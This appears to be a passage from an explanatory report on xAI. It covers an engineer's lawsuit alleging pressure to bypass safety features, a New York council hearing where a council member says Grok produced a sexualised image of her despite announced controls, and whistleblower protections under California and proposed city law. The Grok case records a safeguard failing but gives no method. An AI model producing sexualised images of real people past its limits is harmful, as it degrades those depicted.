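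Kang (2026), drawing on the local broadcaster PIX11, reported in *xAI Safety* that Kim also accused the company of pressing him to bypass safety features. His lawyers had described no such order in June. They mentioned his "refusal to participate in violations" once, without explaining what he had refused to do. The accusation is either new or a loose summary of the earlier ones.

Castillo Madrid testified under oath that she did not know about Kim's dismissal or his allegations. Menin told reporters afterwards that she believed this was a lie, though nobody has shown that it was. The answer is surprising, because newspapers had covered the lawsuit four months earlier and Kim was a witness at the same hearing. But a government affairs manager may have no first-hand knowledge of why an engineer lost his job a year before, and a cautious lawyer would advise her not to guess. The company had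 finally been obliged to send someone, but it still did not explain why it had dismissed Kim.

Menin also told Castillo Madrid that she had used Grok to create a sexualised image of herself within seconds, and asked how that was possible given Grok's "strict controls". Castillo Madrid replied that her safety team "could look into that specific instance", according to the council's news release, quoted in The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026).

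A working check on edits to photographs of real people should have stopped the picture of Menin, because she is a well-known official and X had announced nine months earlier that it would block such pictures. But one picture doesn't show how often Grok's limits failed, and news reports did not describe what Menin typed, which version of Grok she used or how explicit the result was.

In February Musk had defended having no safety department, but in October his company's representative referred a complaint to one. She did not describe its size or powers. A team that investigates individual pictures after a complaint sounds more like product safety or moderation than like the group Kim had worked in. ABC Color's *Concejo de Nueva York califica de “poco creíbles” las respuestas de SpaceX* (2026) reported that Menin found the company's answers hard to believe.

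### What protects an employee who speaks up

Kim could sue because he had complained inside the company. The two men who went to The Verge had much less protection, because Section 1102.5 covers reports to government and to the employer but does not mention journalists. A company can sue former employees for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and they may also worry about their shares or their next employer. In August 2025, xAI had already sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking trade secrets to OpenAI. That case was very different, but it showed that the company was willing to sue former staff. A former employee who was telling the truth could therefore reasonably have asked Field to leave out his name.

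California added a law specifically for AI companies, but it came into force on 1 January 2026, too late for Kim. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally and update them on the company's response. Anonymity offers little protection on a team of three, though, because everyone could guess who wrote the report.

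The law is also narrow. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which roughly means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Kim's warnings about biological weapons might qualify. Large numbers of sexualised pictures would not, and an engineer who saw colleagues release code without review would probably not count as a protected employee. He would have to rely on section 1102.5 instead, which means finding a law that the company had broken. That is easy with CSAM, but in 2025 it was much harder with a degrading picture of an adult.

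Menin's bill, Introduction 2605, would instead give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has long done this for financial fraud, paying informants between 10% and 30% of large penalties. Such a reward could make up for a lost salary or unvested shares, while whistleblowers who sue may spend years in court before they are compensated.

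But a reward is possible only if a company is fined for breaking a law, and much of what The Verge's sources described, such as releasing models in a hurry or letting a safety team wither, was legal. Another of Menin's bills might change that by forbidding companies to sell or deploy an AI system in the city unless a third party had validated it. If the council passed both bills, an engineer who knew that his company had skipped the validation could report the offence and might be paid for doing so. The council was still considering its AI bills in late October.
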